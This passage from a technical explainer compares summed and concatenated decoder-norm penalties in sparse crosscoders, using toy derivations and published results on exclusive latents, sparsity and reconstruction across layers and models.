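| $\lambda$ | Separate, either penalty | Shared plus remainder, $S$ | Shared plus remainder, $J$ | Merged, $S$ | Merged, $J$ |
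|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.131 | 0.335 | 0.286 |
| 0.5 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.603 | 0.935 | 0.738 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.08 | 1.46 | 1.19 |

Under $J$, the merged latent beats the separate latents once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.36, but it never beats the shared-plus-remainder dictionary. By $\lambda = 2.83$, before the apparent crossing at 3.2, the penalty has removed every latent in all three dictionaries. So in this example $J$ favours an accurate description that gives joint occurrences their own latent, rather than an inaccurate merger.

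The merged dictionary uses one fewer latent, which frees a latent to represent something else. At $\lambda = 0.1$, merging raises the loss relative to the best two-latent dictionary by nearly the same amount under both penalties, about 0.160 under $S$ and 0.155 under $J$. When latents are scarce, both penalties can therefore lead to an inaccurate merger.

### Does summing the norms reward sharing by itself?

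$S$ favours neither a shared latent nor a set of unique ones. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which uses crosscoders to compare checkpoints of a language model during training, describes the penalty summed across checkpoints as encouraging both shared and unique features. This overstates the effect of the penalty alone. Compared with $J$, $S$ removes a disadvantage of unique latents but does not encourage them. The crosscoder's common activations make sharing possible, but $S$ does not reduce the penalty for it.

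Minder and colleagues conclude something similar about unique latents. The summed penalty drives a weak decoder norm within a latent to zero, but they conclude that the loss has no inductive bias that helps a crosscoder learn better model-specific latents. These findings are compatible because the norms within a given latent are a separate matter from which latents the dictionary contains.

All of this assumes a penalty proportional to the activation. If it levels off for strong activations, a shared latent can incur a smaller penalty than several layer-specific ones, even when the norms are summed.

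Even a small amount of independent variation between layers also breaks the tie under $S$ in favour of separate latents. Suppose a feature is present at two layers on the same tokens, but its strength varies a little from token to token, independently at each layer, with mean $a$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Two layer-specific latents can each follow the variation at their own layer. A shared latent has only one activation per token. Without a penalty, its best activation is the average of the two strengths, which leaves a total squared error of $\sigma^2$. The penalty under $S$ is the same for both dictionaries, so this error makes the shared latent worse. Under $J$, sharing lowers the penalty by $(2 - \sqrt{2})\lambda a$, or about $0.59\lambda a$, so the shared latent remains better while $\sigma^2$ is below that amount. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this corresponds to a standard deviation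 of up to about 0.24.

Lindsey and colleagues found that many latents in their summed-norm crosscoder had substantial norms at most or all of the 18 layers they studied. If the penalty were the only influence, we would expect few such shared latents, since real activations rarely match exactly, so something else in training must favour sharing.

### A limited number of latents

The most direct candidate is the limited size of the dictionary. Suppose a dictionary has only two latents to represent two features, each present at the same two layers with unit activation and strength. Two shared latents can cover both features at both layers, while two layer-specific latents can cover only half as much, either one feature at both layers or each feature at one layer. Covering a feature at one more layer lowers the loss by $(1 - \lambda/2)^2$ on each token where the feature is active, so sharing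 gives a lower loss under $S$ for every $\lambda$ below 2, where the latents vanish anyway.

Lindsey and colleagues found that their crosscoder reached a lower loss than separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents. They explain that the crosscoder can treat identical features at different layers as one, which frees latents for other features. This explanation is an interpretation, and their comparison did not separate the effect of the freed latents from that of the other difference between the methods, which is that a crosscoder's encoder reads every layer.

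A limited dictionary can also favour splitting. Minder and colleagues give a two-model example in which a concept has the same direction in both models but does not always occur in both. Suppose that, of the tokens where it occurs, 60% have it in both models, 20% only in the first and 20% only in the second. An accurate and readable dictionary would have three latents, one for joint occurrences and one for each model's exclusive occurrences. But two model-specific latents reconstruct everything just as well, and under $S$ both dictionaries have a penalty of 1.6 at $\lambda = 1$. The two-latent dictionary is then preferable when latents are scarce. Under $J$ the three-latent dictionary has a penalty of about 1.25 and the two-latent dictionary 1.6, so the lower penalty may justify the extra latent.

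The same argument applies to layers. Scarcity favours one shared latent when a feature usually occurs at both layers together, and two latents when it often occurs at one layer without the other. Which effect is larger depends on how many features of each kind the studied network has, which neither comparison measures.

### An encoder that reads several layers

A crosscoder can also estimate a feature's activation more reliably than a single-layer autoencoder. Other features interfere with the estimate at each layer because their directions are not exactly perpendicular to that feature's direction. If the interference is independent between layers and has the same variance at each one, averaging the estimates from $L$ layers divides that variance by $L$.

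Pooling information across layers gives the crosscoder an advantage over separately trained autoencoders, but it does not directly favour shared latents within a crosscoder. In an acausal crosscoder, a latent that writes to one layer can still read from all of them. So $L$ layer-specific latents could all learn the same encoder, have identical activations and incur the same total penalty under $S$ as one shared latent. Pooling would favour the shared latent only indirectly, because training would have to find the same good encoder $L$ times to produce the layer-specific latents. No study has measured that effect separately.

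*fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much latents pool across layers. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models, then set one layer's input to zero at a time and recorded the relative change in each latent's activation. For each latent, they divided the sum of these changes by the largest one. The result is 1 if the latent depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them. It averaged about 2 in ordinary crosscoders, even though the latents' decoder norms were spread over nearly all eight layers.

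So a latent can write to many layers while reading mainly from one or two, and sharing in these crosscoders did not require extensive pooling. But Demou and colleagues used BatchTopK with no decoder-norm penalty, so we cannot infer from their result what breaks the tie under $S$. They also trained only one crosscoder of each kind per model.

They attribute the low dependence partly to the reconstruction error, which does not penalise a latent for relying on a single layer. To change this, they randomly set whole layers of the input to zero while training the crosscoder to reconstruct them. A latent that reads only one layer then fails whenever that layer is missing. Adding this masking to an ordinary crosscoder did not raise the average dependence much, but it roughly doubled when they also generated every latent's weights from a small set of patterns shared across layers and latents.

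### Where training starts and where it gets stuck

When many dictionaries have the same loss, the one that training finds depends on its starting point. Consider two latents with identical activations, one writing only to layer 1 with norm 1 and the other only to layer 2 with norm 1. Now transfer the second latent's norm at layer 2 gradually to the first, keeping the reconstruction fixed:

| Share transferred | First latent | Second latent | Total $S$ | Total $J$ |
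|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 2 | 1.62 |
| 100% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 | 1.41 |

Under $J$, the penalty falls along the whole path from split latents to a shared one, so gradient descent can follow it. Under $S$, the penalty is constant along this path, so it pushes the pair in neither direction. With random initial values, every latent starts out writing to every layer. If nothing in the data distinguishes the layers, $S$ does not push latents away from that state, which would favour sharing by default even though the penalty does not reward it.

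Delisle and Tan tested a case close to the exact tie. They trained crosscoders on two identical copies of layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, using each penalty at three values of $\lambda$. They counted a latent as exclusive to one copy if the other copy accounted for less than 10% of its summed decoder norm. Neither penalty produced any exclusive latents, even when they doubled the second copy's component along its dominant direction.

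Training therefore broke the tie under $S$ in favour of sharing in this case. The starting point and the limited dictionary of 8,192 latents both favour sharing, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also used only one random seed for this comparison. Identical copies are also the easiest case for sharing, because the strengths match on every token.

Optimisation can also produce shared latents that should not exist. Tang and colleagues prove that training can stall with one latent covering two unrelated features while another latent is dead. Their example has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and allows one active latent per token. The first latent fires for both features and has decoder vector (½, ½), and the second never fires. Wherever the first latent responds to both features, the encoder and decoder gradients are zero, although a better dictionary exists.

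Suppose the two coordinates are two layers, each one number wide. The stalled latent then appears to represent a feature spread evenly over both layers, but it actually combines two layer-specific features that never occur together. The loss that Tang and colleagues analyse has no decoder-norm penalty, so the example shows that reconstruction error alone can cause training to stall in this way. Adding $S$ would penalise the stalled latent and the correct ones equally, at 1 per token. Adding $J$ instead would penalise the stalled latent by only 0.71.

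### Joining features that merely occur together

The discount under $J$ depends only on activations and norms, so it applies equally to one feature at two layers and to two different features that tend to occur together. Suppose an early layer represents that a text is in French, and on 80% of those tokens a later layer represents that the next word will be French. The numbers are the same as in the partial-overlap example, so $J$ favours one latent for French text in which a French word comes next and another for the remaining French text. A separate latent for each property would be easier to interpret.

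This resembles what Tang and colleagues call feature absorption, where one latent fires on specific cases of a concept and another fires only on the rest. The French feature is still fully represented, but no single latent shows when the feature is active.

$J$ provides some incentive to combine even independent features. If two features of unit strength at different layers are both active, the penalty under $J$ is 2 with separate latents and 1.41 with a joint latent. Adding a latent for when both are active therefore reduces the average penalty by about $0.59\lambda$ times the probability that this happens. For independent features that each occur on 1% of tokens, the reduction is only 0.3% of their combined penalty, which is unlikely to be worth an extra latent. The reduction is much larger for strongly correlated features. If the second feature never occurs without the first, as in the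 French example, no extra latent is needed.

A latent's single activation limits how far this can go. Because that activation multiplies both decoder vectors, a joint latent fits two features well only when they vary in strength together. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes crosscoders over two models without this limit, in which blocks of several numbers replace single activations and only the blocks with the largest norms stay active. On synthetic data with 64 features common to both models and 32 exclusive to each, the crosscoder often put a feature exclusive to the first model and one exclusive to the second into the same block. Each model's decoder could use different numbers within the block, so the features didn't have to vary together. In this experiment, a selection rule that counts a whole block once led unrelated features to share it, but the result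 is only an analogy for $J$, whose latents have one activation and whose discount is smaller.

Some incentive to combine correlated features remains under $S$. If two latents add perpendicular vectors of length 1 to the same layer on the same tokens, replacing them with one latent that adds the sum of those vectors reduces either penalty from 2 to 1.41. Contributions to different layers are always perpendicular in the joined activation vector, so $J$ extends this familiar property of autoencoders across layers, while $S$ limits it to contributions within the same layer. Two correlated features that are both present at several layers can still end up in one latent under $S$.

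### Leaving one feature in two latents

The corresponding risk under $S$ is that one feature ends up in two latents, each of which appears specific to a layer or a model. Minder and colleagues call this Latent Decoupling and looked for signs of it in a summed-norm crosscoder over a base model and its chat version. They searched for pairs of latents, one exclusive to each model, whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They found 109 such pairs, compared with 3,176 latents that appeared exclusive to the chat model.

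Similar directions don't prove that a pair should be one latent. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, and some almost never fired strongly together. In these pairs, the models may represent the same concept but use it on different texts, in which case two latents are a reasonable description. Other pairs overlapped substantially, as expected if the crosscoder had split a common feature. Searching by direction can also miss pairs, especially across layers of one model, because Lindsey and colleagues found that a latent's decoder direction often drifts from layer to layer.

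How much harm each error does depends on what the crosscoder is used for. When the goal is a short description of the whole network, split features are the greater problem because they add latents without adding information. When the goal is to find what is specific to a layer or model, a joint latent can hide a real difference and a split can suggest one that does not exist, so $S$ is not automatically the safer choice.

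Splits may at least be easier to repair. Grouping latents by how similarly they activate should be easier than with separately trained autoencoders, because a crosscoder's latents all come from the same training run. Similar activation isn't enough to tell whether two latents represent one feature or two correlated ones, but under $S$ a researcher can examine both before deciding whether to treat them as one. Under $J$, that decision is made during training, based on how often and how strongly the two occur together.

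## Do trained crosscoders show the predicted difference?

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a difference when they introduced crosscoders in October 2024. In their comparison of two models, crosscoders trained with the summed penalty learned a mix of shared latents and latents specific to one model, while those trained with the concatenated penalty tended to learn only shared latents. The team therefore suggests the concatenated norm when the work doesn't require layer- or model-specific features or a loss comparable with that of separate autoencoders.

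They give no figures for this observation, and because all their reported experiments used the summed norm, they report no count of specific latents under the concatenated norm. The observation also came from crosscoders over two models, not over the layers of one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, from the same team, later made the stronger claim, also without figures, that a norm computed over both models at once "does not result in exclusive features".

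The direction of the claim agrees with the derivations above, in which only $S$ can remove a weak layer from a latent and only $J$ lowers the penalty when layers share a latent. The size of the difference in practice depends on the features in real activations.

### A direct comparison of the two penalties

The only published figures for both penalties appear to be those in an appendix by Delisle and Tan. They trained crosscoders with 8,192 latents on about three million tokens of Wikipedia text, using four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B:

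- two identical copies of the activations at layer 12;
- the same two copies, with the second copy's component along its dominant direction doubled;
- the activations at layers 12 and 16;
- the activations at layer 12 at training step 71,000 and at the end of the model's training.

The first two pairs serve as controls, because neither input contains a feature that the other lacks. For each pair, they trained crosscoders with each penalty at $\lambda$ = 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01. As before, a latent counts as exclusive to one input if that input accounts for more than 90% of the latent's summed decoder norm.

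On the controls, as reported earlier, neither penalty produced exclusive latents. On the other two pairs the summed penalty did, and the concatenated one still produced none. The table gives the percentages for the summed penalty, followed by the global L0 for both:

| Activation pair | $\lambda$ | Exclusive to first input, $S$ | Exclusive to second input, $S$ | Global L0 under $S$ | Global L0 under $J$ |
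|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 12 and 16 | 0.001 | 7.27% | 20.75% | 2707.5 | 3044.8 |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 0.003 | 0.06% | 7.11% | 619.5 | 1003.9 |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 0.01 | 0.02% | 1.07% | 62.9 | 104.1 |
| Step 71,000 and final | 0.001 | 13.43% | 0.64% | 2433.1 | 2766.4 |
| Step 71,000 and final | 0.003 | 0.15% | 0.08% | 756.3 | 1193.1 |
| Step 71,000 and final | 0.01 | 0.10% | 0.02% | 72.6 | 125.7 |

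The control results match the thresholding rule's predictions. With identical copies, a latent has the same true strength in both inputs, so shrinkage removes both norms or neither. In the doubled pair, a latent along the dominant direction should have norms in a ratio of about 1 to 2, so the second input has 67% of the total, well below 90%. In these runs, the summed penalty therefore did not produce exclusive latents where the inputs contained the same features.

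At each $\lambda$, the concatenated penalty left more latents active than the summed one, by 12 to 14% at the lowest coefficient and by 58 to 73% at the other two. Given the results in the table, this difference in sparsity is unlikely to explain why the concatenated runs lack exclusive latents. For layers 12 and 16, the concatenated run with an L0 of 1003.9 had no exclusive latents, although it lies between two summed runs, with L0 values of 619.5 and 2707.5, in which 7% and 28% of latents were exclusive. For the checkpoint pair, the concatenated run with an L0 of 1193.1 also had none and also lies between two summed runs that had some, but the share in the sparser of those two is only 0.23%.

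The single-latent derivation doesn't predict a complete absence of exclusive latents under $J$. Because $J$ preserves the shape of a decoder profile, a feature first computed in layers 13 to 16 should still produce a latent specific to layer 16. At least two things could prevent this. The feature is computed from earlier activations, so it may be partly predictable from them, in which case the best decoder vector at layer 12 isn't zero. The discount for sharing could also lead $J$ to combine the new feature with a correlated one at layer 12. Delisle and Tan also found no exclusive latents in TopK runs, which have no decoder-norm penalty, so reconstruction alone may explain the absence under $J$.

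The cut-off also counts a latent as non-exclusive when its decoder norm is eight times as large at layer 16 as at layer 12, just like a latent with equal norms. Minder and colleagues use a different measure, under which a ratio of five to one is enough for a latent to count as specific to a model. Without the full distribution of relative norms, we can't tell whether the concatenated penalty made every latent's norms nearly equal across the two layers or left many very unequal.

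### Why do exclusive latents become rarer as the penalty grows?

In the table, the total share of exclusive latents falls as $\lambda$ rises from 0.001 to 0.01, from 28% to about 1% for the layer pair and from 14% to about 0.1% for the checkpoint pair. This is the opposite of the simplest reading of the thresholding result, in which a larger $\lambda$ pushes more layers below the threshold and therefore produces more exclusive latents.

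Part of the answer is that, relative to what each latent contributes, the threshold rises less than $\lambda$ does. A latent survives at a layer if the length of the vector it should add there exceeds $\lambda/2$. When fewer latents are active, each must supply more of the activation vector. If the active latents add perpendicular vectors of equal length, that length is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\text{L0}}$. For the layer pair, $\lambda$ grows by a factor of 10 and L0 falls by a factor of 43. The typical contribution therefore grows by a factor of about 6.6, and the threshold rises by a factor of only about 1.5 relative to it.

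This explains why we shouldn't expect a steep increase, but not why the share falls. The share can fall because the rule also removes whole latents. As $\lambda$ rises, an isolated latent whose true strengths differ goes from shared to exclusive to switched off. Suppose one feature should contribute 0.003 at layer 16 and 0.0002 at layer 12, and another should contribute 0.2 and 0.1. At $\lambda$ = 0.001 the threshold is 0.0005, so the first feature has an exclusive latent and the second a shared one. At $\lambda$ = 0.01 the threshold is 0.005, so the first latent is switched off and the second is still shared. If most exclusive latents at the lowest coefficient represent weak features like the first, raising the coefficient will remove them faster than it creates new ones.

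Delisle and Tan did not test this possible explanation. Testing it would require each latent's contribution at both inputs, or a way to follow matched latents from one coefficient to the next.

The runs at the lowest coefficient are also unlike the crosscoders that researchers normally use, because on average more than 2,400 latents were active on a token, while each activation vector in Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 coordinates. With so many active latents, many different combinations can reconstruct the same activations, so a latent's profile may reveal little about any particular feature. The runs at $\lambda$ = 0.01, with L0 values of 63 and 73 under $S$, are closer to ordinary practice. In those runs, the measured difference between the penalties is about one latent in a hundred for the layers and one in a thousand for the checkpoints.

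### What the percentages and the asymmetries leave open

The appendix doesn't state what the percentages are a share of. Four of the twelve can't be shares of all 8,192 latents, the natural choice, if they were rounded normally. 595 latents would be 7.26% and 596 would be 7.28%, so 7.27% is impossible, as are 7.11%, 0.64% and 0.08%. Either Delisle and Tan truncated the percentages, which would fit all twelve, or they divided by a smaller number. That number is likely to be the count of latents active on the test set, since they use these latents elsewhere in the same appendix.

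The number of exclusive latents fell as $\lambda$ rose in either case. At the lowest coefficient, the layer pair had an average L0 of 2707.5, which requires at least 2,708 active latents, so at least about 750 were exclusive. At the highest coefficient, at most about 90 were exclusive, even if the percentage refers to the whole dictionary. The checkpoints had at least about 340 exclusive latents at the lowest coefficient and at most about 10 at the highest.

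The exclusive latents are also unevenly divided between the inputs. At $\lambda$ = 0.003, more than a hundred times as many were exclusive to layer 16 as to layer 12. One would expect this in a residual stream, where later layers mostly add to what is already there. For the checkpoints, however, most of the exclusive latents at the lowest coefficient were exclusive to the earlier checkpoint.

Differences in scale could contribute to both asymmetries. If the two inputs share a scale, the one with larger activations has more contributions above the threshold. If each has its own scale, the penalty treats them more evenly, but Delisle and Tan measure exclusivity after converting the decoder vectors back to their original units. If layer 16's scale were twice layer 12's, a latent would need a ratio of only 4.5 to 1 in the rescaled units to count as exclusive to layer 16, but 18 to 1 to count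 as exclusive to layer 12. Delisle and Tan don't specify which scaling the penalty runs used.

All these results come from a single random seed. When they trained standard crosscoders on the same four pairs with three seeds, only 60 to 73% of latents had a close counterpart in another seed's dictionary. A different seed could therefore make different latents exclusive. It seems unlikely to turn several hundred exclusive latents into none on both informative pairs, but figures such as 0.02%, which is at most two latents, could easily change.

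The experiment also covers only two inputs at a time. With two inputs, $S$ is at most 1.41 times $J$, while with eighteen layers it can be up to 4.2 times $J$. The advantage of sharing under $J$ grows with the number of layers, so the contrast might be larger in a crosscoder over a whole model, but nobody has published that comparison.

### Three clusters under the summed penalty

Several experiments used only the summed penalty. They can show whether specific latents appear under $S$, but not whether $J$ would have prevented them.

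In one experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder to reconstruct both the residual stream before a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and the MLP's output. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that computes new values from the residual stream at each token separately and adds them back to it. The encoder could read only the residual stream before the MLP, so the crosscoder was not fully acausal. When they plotted how each latent's decoder norm was divided between the MLP's input and output, they found three clear clusters: latents that wrote only to the input, latents that wrote only to the output, and latents that wrote to both.

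This case favours specific latents. An MLP's output contains only what that MLP adds, not the accumulated residual stream, so a feature can easily be present before the MLP and absent from its output. The clusters may therefore be due to the choice of activations as much as to the penalty.

The same team trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms again formed three clusters. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents specific to it, which together made up 0.8 to 1% of the dictionary. Delisle and Tan found a similar share, 1.09%, for layers 12 and 16 at their highest coefficient, although the inputs and definitions differ.

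Kissane and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment outside Anthropic in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, using 400 million tokens. It had an L0 of 81 and explained about 78% of the variance in each model. They also found three clusters, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model, together 1.7% of the dictionary. The clusters are therefore reproducible across laboratories and models, at least under the summed penalty.

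Thresholding explains only part of the clustering. It sets many norms to exactly zero, which puts a peak at each end of the distribution of relative norms, but it doesn't empty the space between those peaks and the middle. If features had every possible ratio of strengths between the two models, those just above the threshold would keep a small norm in the weaker model and fill that space. A clear gap there suggests that intermediate features are rare in the data, or that latents compete in a way that the calculation for a single latent omits.

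Mishra-Sharma and colleagues provide some support for the first explanation. They generated synthetic activations for two imaginary models from a known set of shared and exclusive features. A summed-norm crosscoder trained on this data reproduced the three clusters, and its split of exclusive latents between the models followed the true proportions. So a summed-norm crosscoder can separate two distinct kinds of feature when the inputs contain them. They didn't train a concatenated-norm crosscoder on the same data, so we can't tell whether the summed penalty was necessary.

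In a second version of the synthetic data, Minder and colleagues drew all the features from a common pool and varied how often each occurred in both models at once. Those that seldom did became exclusive latents, in similar numbers for the two models. This matches the earlier calculation for a concept that often occurs in only one of two models. An exclusive latent can therefore appear even when both models have the feature, and they conclude that many exclusive latents under the summed penalty are artifacts.

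### Profiles over many layers

For crosscoders with more than two layers, the published evidence is mostly decoder profiles from summed-norm crosscoders. Lindsey and colleagues plotted the profiles of 50 randomly chosen latents from their 18-layer crosscoder. Most peaked at one layer and weakened on both sides. The decline was sudden in some, which indicates a latent limited to one layer or a few neighbouring layers, but it was more often gradual.

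Gradual profiles are compatible with the thresholding rule. The rule subtracts the same amount from every layer, so with a threshold of 0.15, true strengths of (1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) become (0.85, 0.65, 0.45, 0.25, 0.05, 0). The decline is still gradual but reaches zero sooner. To detect the effect of the penalty, one would need to know the true strengths or train a second crosscoder with the concatenated norm.

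The team's largest acausal crosscoder in this respect covered ten layers in each of three models of different sizes. They summarised its 30-entry decoder profiles with nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates each profile as a sum of a few recurring patterns. They extracted four patterns. One covered the early layers of all three models and another the late layers. The other two covered the middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger ones. So under the summed penalty, latents can be specific to a range of depths while being shared between models. Lindsey and colleagues call this analysis very preliminary, and the four patterns don't show how many latents have norms near zero outside their range.

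Demou and colleagues found decoder norms spread almost evenly over eight layers in BatchTopK crosscoders trained without a norm penalty. This fits the idea that the summed penalty makes profiles uneven, but the models, layers and dictionary sizes differ from Anthropic's.

In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Hansen reports that he tried summed per-layer norms in cross-layer transcoders for the Qwen 3 models. These transcoders read the residual stream at one layer and predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. He says that summing the norms made little difference to how unevenly the active latents were distributed over the layers, although it widened the range of decoder norms. He gives no figures. His dictionaries were causal, and their penalty levelled off for strong activations, so the calculations for a proportional penalty don't apply directly. He also measured the number of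 active latents at each layer, which could stay the same even if individual latents became more specific.

### Sensitivity to the initial decoder norm

A comparison of penalties can also depend on the initial norm of the decoder vectors. Kissane and colleagues report that Neel Nanda, one of their group, found training "quite sensitive" to this norm in crosscoders that span several layers rather than several models. They give no measurements, so it is unclear whether he meant that it affects reconstruction, sparsity or the number of dead latents.

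The initial norm could matter because their code, published as *crosscoder model diff replication*, sets the encoder from the decoder. It gives every latent a random decoder vector of length 0.08 for each model and copies these vectors into the encoder. Doubling the initial norm therefore doubles both the activation and the decoder norm, which quadruples the latent's contribution to the reconstruction and its penalty. In the harmless rescaling described earlier, the activation instead shrinks as the decoder grows.

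The initial norm also affects the two penalties differently. Every latent in such a scheme starts with equal norms at all layers, the case in which the two penalties differ most. With eighteen layers and an initial norm of 0.08 at each, $S$ is 1.44 and $J$ is 0.34, so at the same $\lambda$ the summed-norm run starts with a penalty more than four times as large. If both runs use a starting norm that works well for only one of them, the other's poor start could cause some of the difference between the trained dictionaries.

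Delisle and Tan's general recipe instead starts each latent's joined decoder vector at length one, or about 0.71 for each of the two inputs, and restores that length after every training step. If they also did this in the penalty runs, $J$ was 1 for every latent throughout, and their concatenated penalty was a plain L1 penalty on the activations. The best achievable dictionary would be the same, since only the product of activation and decoder vector matters, but training could take a different path to it. No published experiment varies the initial norm under both penalties, so it is unknown how much of the contrast in exclusive latents depends on that norm.

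## How does the choice change the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction?

The concatenated penalty should give lower reconstruction error at a given global L0, which counts a latent once no matter how many layers it writes to. The summed penalty should do better when sparsity is measured by the latent-layer count, which includes a latent once for every layer it writes to.

### One dictionary under both counts

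Suppose a crosscoder over six layers has one latent for each of three features. Feature A has a strength of 0.6 at three layers and 0.4 at the other three. Feature B has a strength of 1 at a single layer. Feature C has a strength of 0.8 at one layer and 0.2 at another. Each latent has an activation of 1 when its feature is present. The features are rare, occur independently and have perpendicular directions, so the formulas for one isolated latent are close approximations.

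On a token with all three features, global L0 is 3 and the latent-layer count is 6 + 1 + 2 = 9. Without $\lambda$, the summed penalty is 5 and the concatenated penalty is about 3.07. The summed penalty would equal the latent-layer count if every vector that a latent adds to a layer had length one. The concatenated penalty would equal global L0 if every latent's joined contribution had length one. A feature with a strength of 1 at each of $k$ layers adds 1 to global L0, $\sqrt{k}$ to the concatenated penalty, and $k$ to the latent-layer count. The concatenated penalty is therefore closer to global L0 than the summed penalty is, but it is still larger for a feature that occupies more layers.

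$S$ removes a latent's vector at a layer once $\lambda$ exceeds twice the feature's strength there. $J$ removes a whole latent once $\lambda$ exceeds twice its joined strength, which is about 1.25 for A, 1 for B and 0.82 for C. The error column below includes only what the penalty has removed. It excludes the shrinkage of the remaining vectors, which refitting the decoder after training can undo.

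| Penalty | $\lambda$ | What remains | Global L0 | Latent-layer count | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | below 0.4 | everything | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| $S$ | 0.4 to 0.8 | all but C's weaker layer | 3 | 8 | 0.04 |
| $S$ | 0.8 to 1.2 | A at three layers, B, C at one layer | 3 | 5 | 0.52 |
| $S$ | 1.2 to 1.6 | B, C at one layer | 2 | 2 | 1.60 |
| $S$ | 1.6 to 2 | B | 1 | 1 | 2.24 |
| $J$ | below 1.65 | everything | 3 | 9 | 0 |
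| $J$ | 1.65 to 2 | A, B | 2 | 7 | 0.68 |
| $J$ | 2 to 2.5 | A | 1 | 6 | 1.68 |

With two latents left, the reconstruction error is 0.68 under $J$ and 1.60 under $S$. With one left, it is 1.68 under $J$ and 2.24 under $S$. $S$ does better when sparsity is measured by the number of latent-layer pairs instead. Its error is 0.52 with five pairs, while $J$ has an error of 0.68 with seven. $S$ also has a slightly lower error with two pairs than $J$ has with six.

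This happens because $J$ keeps the latents with the largest joined strengths, which minimizes the error for a given number of latents, while $S$ keeps the latent-layer pairs with the largest individual strengths, which minimizes the error for a given number of pairs. The conflict is clearest for feature A, which contributes more in total than B or C but is fairly weak at every layer, so $S$ removes it first and $J$ removes it last.

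Features overlap in a trained crosscoder, and the penalty also influences which of them share a latent. $J$ penalises a shared latent less than separate ones, which should reduce global L0 further. Under $S$, several dictionaries can have the same penalty, so global L0 depends partly on which of them training finds. The latent-layer count is less informative under $J$ because, without a cut-off, nearly every active latent writes to every layer, and the count is roughly global L0 times the number of layers.

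### Anthropic's claim about the frontier

When Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024, they stated that the concatenated version is more efficient at optimising the frontier of squared error and global L0 across all layers. They weighed this advantage against the reasons for preferring the sum. The frontier is the curve of the lowest errors that a method reaches at each level of sparsity.

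The claim agrees in direction with the example above, but the note gives no curve or figures for it. All the note's experiments used the summed norm, so readers cannot work out the size of the advantage from its other results either. The advantage could be large for a crosscoder over many layers and negligible for one over two.

No later measurement seems to have filled this gap. Delisle and Tan come closest. They trained crosscoders with each penalty and reported global L0, but gave no reconstruction error for those runs. The concatenated runs had higher L0, but that doesn't by itself count against the concatenated penalty, since the extra active latents may have reduced the error enough to justify them.

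### Comparing the loss with that of separate autoencoders

Researchers often want to know whether a crosscoder describes a model better than separate autoencoders for each layer. The training loss seems convenient for this comparison because it combines reconstruction error and sparsity in one number.

Any set of single-layer autoencoders can be rewritten as a crosscoder with one latent for every latent in the set. Each crosscoder latent has the original latent's encoder and decoder vectors at that latent's layer and zeros at all other layers. The activations and reconstructions stay the same, and so does the penalty, because $S$ and $J$ are equal for a latent confined to one layer. If training finds the best solution, a crosscoder with as many latents as the whole set therefore can't have a higher loss than the set, whichever penalty it uses.

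But what a lower loss means depends on the penalty. Under $S$, the loss splits into one part per layer, and each part has the form of an autoencoder's loss. A lower total means that, on average over the layers, the crosscoder reconstructs more accurately, adds less total length to do so, or both. The comparison still favours the crosscoder because its encoder can use information from other layers.

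Under $J$, the loss can fall even if no layer's reconstruction or sparsity improves. Suppose 18 layers have identical activations and their 18 separate autoencoders have learned identical dictionaries. Merging each set of 18 matching latents into one shared latent leaves every reconstruction unchanged, and each is still a sum of the same number of vectors, but the penalty falls by 76%. If the penalty made up half of the autoencoders' total loss, the merger would reduce that loss by 38%. The lower loss reflects a shorter description of the whole model, with one latent in place of each set of 18.

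Training with $J$ and then calculating the loss with $S$ from the finished decoder partly avoids this problem. This removes the discount from the reported loss, but it puts the crosscoder at a disadvantage because it was trained to minimise the loss with $J$.

### One crosscoder against eighteen autoencoders

Lindsey and colleagues trained acausal crosscoders with the summed penalty on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model, and compared them with sets of 18 autoencoders, one per layer. Both methods used the same fixed penalty coefficient. For each of several training compute budgets, they varied the number of training steps and the number of latents and selected the best combination.

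A crosscoder latent has an encoder and a decoder vector for each of the 18 layers, so a crosscoder with $F$ latents takes as much compute to train as 18 autoencoders with $F$ latents each, or $18F$ in total. With the same total number of latents as the autoencoders, the crosscoder takes 18 times as much compute to train for the same number of steps, so it has to use each latent much more effectively to be competitive.

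| Held equal | Compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of latents | Loss | The crosscoder's is substantially lower |
| Loss | Training compute | The crosscoder needs about twice as much at large budgets |
| Training compute | Squared error and global L0 | The crosscoder does much better |

The penalty was $S$, so the first result did not benefit from a discount for spreading. The second shows that learning the layers' common structure jointly is less efficient than learning it again at each layer, although the factor of two is much smaller than the factor of 18 that the crosscoder starts with.

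For the third, the team took the dictionary with the lowest loss at each compute budget and plotted its squared error against its L0, summing L0 over the 18 autoencoders. They call the crosscoder's benefit "dramatic". Some of that benefit comes from how global L0 is counted and doesn't make any single layer easier to describe. A feature that persists through the whole model adds 18 to the autoencoders' total but only 1 to the crosscoder's.

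These points also don't form a frontier in the usual sense, because they differ in amount of training and dictionary size but all use the same sparsity coefficient. The team also didn't report a latent-layer count. Their evidence about single layers comes from the loss, which includes an L1 approximation of that count, and L1 and L0 can change separately.

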